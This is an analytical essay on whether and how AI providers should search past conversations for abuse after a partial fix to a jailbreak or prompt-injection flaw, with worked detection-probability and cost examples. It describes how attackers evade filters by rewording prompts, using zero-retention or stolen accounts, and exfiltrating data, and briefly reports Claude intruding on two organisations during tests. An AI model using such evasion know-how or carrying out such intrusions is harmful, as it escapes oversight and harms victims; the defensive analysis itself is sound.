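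Google creates anonymised *shingles* for its most restricted Gemini model, but does not state how long it keeps them. In text analysis, shingles are short, overlapping sequences of words or characters that software uses to recognise similar documents. A provider that kept shingles after deleting the prompts could check whether distinctive wording from a jailbreak had appeared before. However, a paraphrase might share few shingles with the original, and anonymous shingles might not reveal which account sent the prompt.

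Network records can help reviewers find prompt injections that sent data out. If reviewers know the attacker's address, they can search for earlier connections to it from the provider's servers or the customer's network. A match means that some data probably left, but reviewers often can't tell which data. If the attacker sent stolen files through a service that the victim also uses for work, the traffic may be hard to distinguish from the victim's own. A jailbreak usually leaves nothing unusual in these records, because the answer reaches the user the same way as any other.

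Decoys can reveal a theft even when no log of it exists. A company might plant a false password in a mailbox that its assistant can read and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. The alarm would still go off if the thief tried the password months after the provider had deleted the conversation. But the company must have planted the decoy before the attack, and the attacker has to take it. If 1% of mailboxes contain a decoy and an attacker empties 20 mailboxes at random, the chance that at least one of them has a decoy is only about 18%. An untouched decoy is therefore weak evidence that nobody stole anything.

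Reports from victims can reveal harm that no detector was designed to find. But many victims never notice the harm. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed Claude's intrusions. A person who loses money to a scam is also unlikely to know that a jailbroken model wrote the messages.

Some agents also leave traces on public websites, like those Transluce found. These traces can expose an agent that posts or changes something in public, but not a private answer in a chat window.

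### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

A company can truthfully say it has no evidence of exploitation whether it searched everything carefully and found nothing, searched only the last few days, or did not search at all. How much the statement should reassure customers depends heavily on which of these the company did.

Even official statements can leave unclear how past activity was checked. After the attempted hack on its civil rights website, the US Department of Education said that its "system operations reviews" had found "no evidence of any impact to our website or databases", according to MPR News. From that statement, readers at least know that someone looked, and at which systems. The public record for EchoLeak, reproduced by GCVE, lists exploitation only as "none", with no period or method.

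How strongly an empty search suggests that no exploit occurred depends on how likely the search was to find one. In the running example, a single exploit has a 63.75% chance of being in a readable conversation, and the two-stage scan catches 85.5% of the cases it can read. The chance of finding the exploit is therefore 63.75% × 85.5%, or about 55%.

Suppose 1,000 companies were in this position and 200 of them had suffered exactly one exploit each. Their searches would find it at 109 companies and miss it at 91. The 800 unaffected companies would also find nothing, assuming human reviewers had removed all false alarms. Of the 891 companies with an empty search, 91 would have had an exploit. An empty search therefore lowers the chance of an exploit from 20% to about 10%, so a company that announced "no exploitation" on this basis would be wrong about one time in ten.

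Changing the assumptions about the records or the detector changes the result a great deal:

| What the company did | Chance of finding a single exploit | Chance that one occurred, after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0% | 20% |
| Searched 64% of conversations, but the attacker used an unfamiliar variant | 11% | 18% |
| Suspended deletion a week late, then searched 49% | 42% | 13% |
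| Searched 64% | 55% | 10% |
| Searched everything | 85.5% | 3.5% |

The second row uses the variant from the earlier calculation, which the first detector caught only 20% of the time. Even a search of well over 100 million conversations gives the company almost no information about such a variant. The starting estimate of a 20% chance that an exploit had occurred is also a guess, and somebody who thought the flaw was easy to find might reasonably start at 60%. The same search, again finding nothing, would then leave a 41% chance that an exploit had occurred.

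A search that finds nothing is much better evidence against widespread abuse than against abuse by a single user. If there were ten exploits and each had an independent 55% chance of discovery, the search would miss all ten only about 0.03% of the time. A company could then say with some confidence that the reported method had not been widely used, but it could not rule out one careful user.

However, the exploits may not be independent. If one person carried out all ten from a single account, and that account had a 15% chance of having zero retention, the company would miss all of them at least 15% of the time, almost 400 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. If abusers prefer zero-retention accounts and the chance is 50%, even 100 exploits from one account could all go unnoticed half the time. Deletion creates a similar problem if someone used the flaw only in the first ten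 days.

Abusers cannot easily get a zero-retention account directly, because OpenAI approves each customer. But they may be able to use, perhaps unknowingly, a product whose maker has one. They could also steal a business customer's login. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen enterprise credentials, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. A company may therefore be able to read a smaller share of the abuse than of its traffic as a whole.

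### What an informative notice would disclose

Customers could judge an empty search for themselves if the company published four facts about it. In the running example they would be:

- **Period searched:** the last 30 days of a 40-day exposure window, with the evidence for when the window began.
- **Coverage:** 64% of conversations in the window. The company had deleted 21% and never stored the other 15%, which came from customers with zero retention.
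- **Method:** two automated detectors followed by human review, with an explanation of whether the company counted failed attempts as exploitation.
- **Tested sensitivity:** 85.5% for the reported method and 18% for an unfamiliar variant.

OpenAI came fairly close to this in its 2023 account of the ChatGPT leak, but gave no estimate of how many cases the search might have missed.

Publishing the period and coverage of a review would give attackers little help, since providers already publish their retention terms. Publishing its sensitivity is riskier while only a partial fix is in place, because an attacker could infer from a low figure for variants that rewording the prompt may be worthwhile. The company could give that figure to affected customers in confidence and publish it after the full fix.

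The coverage figure also helps some customers decide whether to search their own logs. A business with zero retention may take "no evidence of exploitation" to cover its own conversations. If the provider states in the notice that it could not read them, the business knows that nobody has checked them and that it would have to search its own logs before those expire too.

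## Should a partial fix trigger a review, and how far should it go?

A company usually has to decide on a look-back review within days of a partial fix, while it still has most of its records. It may know only one way to exploit the flaw and have no sign that anyone has done so. It can search its records immediately, wait until its engineers have removed the cause, or decide not to search. Few people have publicly debated this choice for AI systems, so most of the arguments for and against searching have no known author. The strength of these arguments depends partly on how well quick fixes work.

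### How much a quick fix leaves open

Some quick fixes work well, even against attacks that differ from the reported one. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested five defences on three language models against six kinds of jailbreak. They had another model write up to 1,000 similar attacks from as little as one successful example of each kind, and used these to build the defences. The best defence was a retrained filter that checks prompts before the model answers. It cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and of variants it had not seen by 93.6%.

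The variants kept about one-fifteenth of their former success rate. Filters that look for fixed text patterns lost more of their effect on variants than the retrained filter did. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers chose the variants themselves, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting a prompt until it gets through. Peng and colleagues also assume that the company can recognise harmful answers after sending them. A company that relies on quick fixes therefore already needs some of the tools for a look-back review.

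Defences also weaken over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on the first month of a collection of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from 2023. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own labels kept the share at 0.3% overall, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless queries. The study used jailbreaks from public collections and left out attackers who adapt to the detector, so private methods could be harder to catch.

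*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 563,349 records from an online game in which players used a language model to guard a virtual bank account and tried to trick the models guarding other accounts. When the victims of a break-in returned within a week, they changed their defence 78% of the time. The success rate of attacks from the same family then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to attacks on other defenders. The changes helped, but some attacks from that family still worked. Amateurs wrote these defences for older models, so a large provider should do better.

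Repairs to ordinary software can fail in a similar way. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests between attacking and defending AI agents. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of these rounds, a test confirmed that the patch stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and later succeeded. The rounds were parts of continuing sessions, so 115 out of 117 is not a failure rate for patches in general. Unlike that attacker, users of a hosted chat service cannot read its new filter, although they can test it with many prompts.

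A simple mathematical model in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows why narrow repairs take so long. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, the defender meets one at random in each round, and each repair stops only that attack. When *k* attacks remain, the chance of meeting a new one is *k*/*N*, so the expected wait is *N*/*k* rounds. The expected time to stop them all is:

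**N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)**

For 100 attacks, that is about 519 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, the same formula with *N* = 10 gives about 29 rounds. Real attackers do not choose at random, and a large family that the defender rarely encounters can go unrepaired for a long time. A look-back review could shorten the process by showing engineers which attacks people have already used.

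### What *Deployment corrections* proposes

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed from cybersecurity to design a four-stage process for incidents with advanced AI models:

1. **Preparation:** the developer identifies likely threats, decides what should trigger a response, and settles who can order one.
2. **Monitoring and analysis:** it collects data on how people use the model, investigates alerts, and passes serious cases to decision-makers.
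3. **Execution:** it alerts the authorities, assesses the severity, contains the incident and works to remove the cause.
4. **Recovery and follow-up:** it decides whether to restore the service, notifies customers, and examines why its earlier risk assessment missed the problem.

The last three stages do not include a search of earlier interactions for other uses of the same flaw. A developer would probably have to read some records to assess the severity, and in one of the paper's invented scenarios the company identifies the abusers during follow-up. But the process begins with a detected incident, and when a researcher reports a flaw, there may be no known incident to investigate.

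O'Brien and colleagues explain why containment can come too late. If a user has obtained a design for a dangerous pathogen and circulated it widely, disabling the account no longer contains the incident. A look-back review could not retrieve the design either, but it could allow the developer to tell the authorities that the design exists. In this process, the best time to begin the review would be after containment, while engineers are still working on the cause.

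### Reasons to search before the full fix

The most obvious reason to act quickly is that records expire. This supports preserving the records more than searching them immediately, because the company can suspend deletion without reading anything and search them a month later. It also supports an early warning to customers who hold their own logs, because the company cannot suspend deletion on their systems.

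Victims may also still be able to protect themselves, but preserving records doesn't help them do so. A stolen password stays useful to a thief until the owner changes it. After its July search of test runs, Anthropic worked with the organisations it could reach to repair the damage, and it encouraged other AI labs to do similar reviews. Anthropic is the closest thing to a named supporter of look-back reviews, although its appeal concerned evaluations, not customers' conversations. CISA's forensic triage is also done early, while there is still time to find intruders and remove them.

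The argument from victims is weaker for jailbreaks because the company often cannot identify the victims. An early search may still let the company block an account before its user finishes a long project.

A partial fix can also alert abusers, who may delete old chats or open another account when their method stops working. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders sometimes need to hide that they have noticed an attacker so that they can learn who the attacker is and what they want. A provider could do this by recording uses of a jailbreak for a few hours before blocking it. With prompt injection, delaying the fix would mean knowingly leaving innocent users exposed. Copying the records just before installing the fix preserves the evidence without that risk.

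A user whose account has been banned may still have another one. *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (Jones and Acharya, 2026) reports that OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account in 2025 whose owner later became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. The report does not mention a jailbreak, but a user banned after a jailbreak could also have a second account. Reviewers who look for linked accounts early have a better chance of finding the second one while the person is still using it.

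### Reasons to wait

An early search uses incomplete indicators, because the company may know only the wording in one report, and its engineers may find other ways of using the flaw as they investigate the cause. If the company waits, it can search once with a better detector. However, an early search can find people who used the reported method, and a later one can find those who used other methods. The early work is unlikely to be wasted if the company has kept the records and the tools.

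The people who understand the flaw well enough to search for it are often also needed for the full fix. If the review delays that fix, everyone stays exposed for longer. This is a serious objection at a small company, but a large one can have separate staff run most of the search, and any variants of the flaw they find should help the engineers.

The danger of false reassurance is harder to dismiss. If an early search finds nothing, managers may give the full fix a lower priority or tell customers that nobody used the flaw. Piet and colleagues trained a detector that looked almost perfect at first, but nine months later it was missing about one jailbreak in 18. A team that had tested it only in the first month would have trusted a clean result far too much.

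But a company can give the same false reassurance without searching, so the better protection is to publish the search's limits along with its result. In the earlier example, a search that found nothing still left about a 10% chance of abuse, which is too high to dismiss.

### Reasons not to review routinely

Companies learn of many jailbreaks, and most probably do little damage. Anthropic expects "many minor jailbreaks" of its models and some narrow ones that allow a specific harmful act. It is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. On 30 June it said that nobody had found one for Fable 5. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, likewise distinguishes a single toxic answer from a method that reliably gets a user through all the steps of a harmful project. A company that searched every stored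 conversation after each toxic answer would have little time for other work.

Peng and colleagues make a similar distinction for quick fixes, which suit failures that each do little harm because the company can repair the flaw before much damage builds up. Quick fixes may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm. Peng and colleagues also point out that people may first use a jailbreak for something trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, and later for something dangerous. A company should therefore judge a flaw by the most harmful use it could allow, not just by the example in the report.

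Another objection is the risk of flagging innocent people. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, raised it when Canada's government asked OpenAI to report dangerous users more reliably. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalled that automatic reporting of child pornography had caught parents who had photographed their child in the bath, and that no-fly lists had barred innocent people, who then struggled to get their names removed.

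Look-back reviews, which he was not discussing, could do similar damage. A novelist or security researcher might lose an account, or a company might pass a harmless conversation to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI gave no baseline, so readers cannot tell whether that number is high for the company. The best answer to the objection is to require much stronger evidence than a flag before acting against a user.

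Leyton-Brown also asked what expectations of privacy people should have when companies monitor their conversations. A look-back makes that question more pressing because the company made the mistake, and nearly all the people whose conversations it searches did nothing wrong. Some may have written about their health or marriage. Others may have deleted a conversation, expecting it to be gone, when the company had kept it.

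A staged search addresses much of this objection. In the running example, software scans 200 million conversations, but people read only 371, about 200 of them harmless. Providers already commonly run automated safety checks on conversations. But the preserved copy is a privacy risk even if nobody reads most of it, so the company should record every search and set a deletion date at the start.

The company should also limit what reviewers search for. The Canadian government asked OpenAI to review previously flagged cases to check that it had reported them properly to the police. OpenAI said that under its newer rules it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account to the police when it banned the account. Rereading an old case can lead to a different and perhaps better decision, but it can also give a conversation consequences that the company's rules did not provide for when the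 user wrote it. Reviewers who are looking for one jailbreak should therefore not search for every other breach of the rules, though they should still act if they find an imminent threat to someone's life.

### A worked decision

Suppose the company in the running example thinks there is a 20% chance that someone abused the flaw. As calculated earlier, its review has about a 55% chance of finding a single exploit (54.5% before rounding). Suppose, with invented figures, that finding the exploit would avoid $2 million of harm, for example because victims could change stolen passwords, and that the review costs $60,000. The expected benefit is then:

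**20% × 54.5% × $2 million = $218,000**

The company should do the review because its expected benefit is $158,000 more than its cost. If the chance of abuse is only 2%, the expected benefit falls to about $22,000, which is $38,000 less than the review costs. The review breaks even when the chance of abuse is 5.5%.

The company will seldom know whether the chance that someone exploited the flaw is 2% or 20%. It can consider how easy the flaw was to find, how long it was exposed, and whether the method was already circulating. These clues leave a lot of room for judgement, so a company that would prefer not to do a review can easily choose a low figure.

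Preserving the records can make sense even if the chance really is 2%. At 10 kilobytes each, 200 million conversations fill about two terabytes, which is cheap to store. Suppose preserving them costs $3,000, including staff time. Suppose also that someone abused 20 out of 1,000 flaws like this one, and that a warning sign, such as a complaint from a victim, later appears for 12 of those 20 and for 28 of the other 980.

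If the company reviews only the 40 flaws with a warning sign, it spends $2.4 million on reviews and avoids about $13.1 million of harm (12 × 54.5% × $2 million). The gain is about $10.7 million, or $10,700 for each of the 1,000 flaws, which is more than three times the cost of preserving the records. Without the preserved records, the company might have nothing to search when a warning sign appears.

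Waiting for a sign also delays the review. If the delay halves the harm that victims can still avoid, the gain falls to about $4,100 per flaw, only slightly more than the $3,000. The company would also never review the eight abused flaws that produced no sign.

The calculation leaves out several things that could change the decision:

- **Very large harms.** An average of $2 million can hide a small chance of catastrophe. If one case of abuse in 1,000 caused $1 billion of avoidable harm, that alone would add $1 million to the average.
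- **A slower repair.** If the review delays the full fix by three days, and each day causes $30,000 of expected harm, it costs another $90,000. At a 20% chance of abuse, the review would still be worthwhile, but by only $68,000.
- **Innocent users.** The $60,000 does not include lost privacy, or the harm to someone whose account the company wrongly suspends.
- **Better defences.** The $218,000 does not include what engineers learn from variants that the review finds.
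- **Who pays.** The company pays for the review, while much of the avoided harm would have fallen on other people. This is part of the incentive not to look, and it means that a review can be worthwhile for society but not for the company.

### Three possible rules

A company that decides case by case whether to review past interactions must make a difficult estimate during an emergency, and it has a stake in the answer. A rule it adopts in advance is harder to bend. The rule could require a review after every partial fix, require one only when the flaw's severity passes a threshold, or require the company to preserve records at once and review them in stages.

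Suppose the company confirms 100 flaws a year. Ten are like the first example, with a 20% chance of abuse and $2 million of avoidable harm. The other 90 are minor, with a 2% chance of abuse and $100,000 of avoidable harm. Reviewing a minor flaw costs $60,000 and has an expected benefit of $1,090. Reviewing all 90 would lose about $5.3 million a year, more than the $1.58 million gained by reviewing the ten serious ones.

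A severity threshold avoids that waste if the company rates flaws correctly. If it mistakes two of the ten serious flaws for minor ones, it forgoes $316,000. Such mistakes are likely soon after a report. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, for example, reviewers may raise a jailbreak's level because it is more dangerous when combined with other unresolved findings. Severity also increases roughly exponentially with each level, so raising the threshold by one level would exclude flaws several times as serious.

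The scale is also of little use for other kinds of harm. It is built around the same tasks as Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which do not cover scams without malware, so it gives little guidance on a jailbreak used for romance fraud. A company would need other thresholds for fraud, weapons and leaks of personal data.

Preserving records gives the company a chance to correct a wrong rating, but it isn't worthwhile for every flaw. At $3,000 each, preserving records for the 92 flaws rated minor would cost $276,000, which would be worth spending only if it led the company to both of the underrated flaws in time. The company should preserve records when a flaw *could* do serious harm, even if abuse seems unlikely, but not when the flaw could produce only trivial results.

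| | Review always | Review above a threshold | Preserve now, review in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Every partial fix | A serious rating, which the company revisits when new facts emerge | Any partial fix to a flaw that could do serious harm |
| **Start date** | The day the flaw first appeared, or the oldest record if that day is unknown | The last test that showed the safeguard working, minus a safety margin | The oldest surviving record for a cheap first scan; a narrower period for later stages if the evidence supports it |
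| **After the full fix** | Repeat the whole search | Repeat it if engineers found another way to use the flaw or raised its rating | Search the days since the partial fix, and run any new indicators over the older records |
| **When to stop** | When the company has completed a fixed list of checks | When a tested detector and a search of linked accounts find no new cases | When the next stage would cost more than its expected benefit |
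| **Notices** | To confirmed victims | To confirmed victims, and to probable ones if the harm could be severe | To confirmed victims as soon as a stage finds them, and early to customers whose records the company cannot read |
| **Before a ban** | Human review; usually a warning for minor misuse | Human review by two people, because the accusation is serious | Human review; only temporary limits until the evidence is complete |

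The staged rule is the best default for flaws that could do serious harm. The company can start by scanning for the reported wording, which takes little effort and may find a victim on the first day, and then decide whether to build a broader detector. If the flaw is clearly severe, or the company already has evidence of abuse, it should go straight to a full review. The threshold then helps the company decide how quickly to move through the stages, and the company keeps the records even if the early rating is low.

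A company with regular safety tests could set the start date of its search by counting back from the last test the safeguard passed, as in the blood-safety rule. If a safeguard passed a relevant test on 1 March and failed on 10 April, the search might begin on 15 February in case the March test was wrong. A company with no such test should begin with its oldest record. In either case, the start date should not depend on when the researcher reported the flaw.

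The case for repeating the whole search after the full fix depends on what the engineers have learned. In the worked example, an empty search leaves about a 10% chance that abuse occurred, and most of that chance comes from conversations the company cannot read. Even a perfect second search of the same records would have an expected benefit of only about $41,500, which does not justify another $60,000 review but could justify a $20,000 one that reuses the existing tools. The company might learn more by asking customers to search their own logs.

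If any past abuse used a new variant that the first search had only an 18% chance of recognising in a readable conversation, a perfect second search would have an expected benefit of about $214,000. Either way, the company should also search the days between the partial fix and the full fix, because no earlier review could have covered all of them.

By the same reasoning, the company can stop the review when it has no new indicators, no unexplored linked accounts and no further records it could reasonably obtain. It should delete the preserved copy on the date it set, except for confirmed cases and anything the law requires it to keep. If it learns of a new variant before that date, it can reopen the review.

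Notices to victims should explain what happened, what information the attacker may have obtained and what the victim should do. They should not include the full text of the attack while the fix is only partial. In the game that Chen and colleagues studied, players could read every attack on their account. Within a week, they reused against other players 10% of the attacks that had broken their own defence, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they had not received. The game rewarded attacking, and most of the reuse came from players who were already active attackers, so few ordinary customers would do the same. But a single customer could spread a working method. Chen and colleagues suggest testing notices that describe the technique without the full text.

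Before banning an account, a reviewer should read the whole conversation and check that the model actually complied. The reviewer should also check that the account's owner was responsible, because someone may have stolen the login or the instructions may have come from a web page. The confirmed cases will probably include the person who reported the flaw, and may include the company's own testers. The company should explain the reason for a ban and let a different reviewer hear an appeal, unless telling the user would endanger someone or spoil an investigation. If the danger is immediate, the company can limit the account first and finish these checks afterwards.
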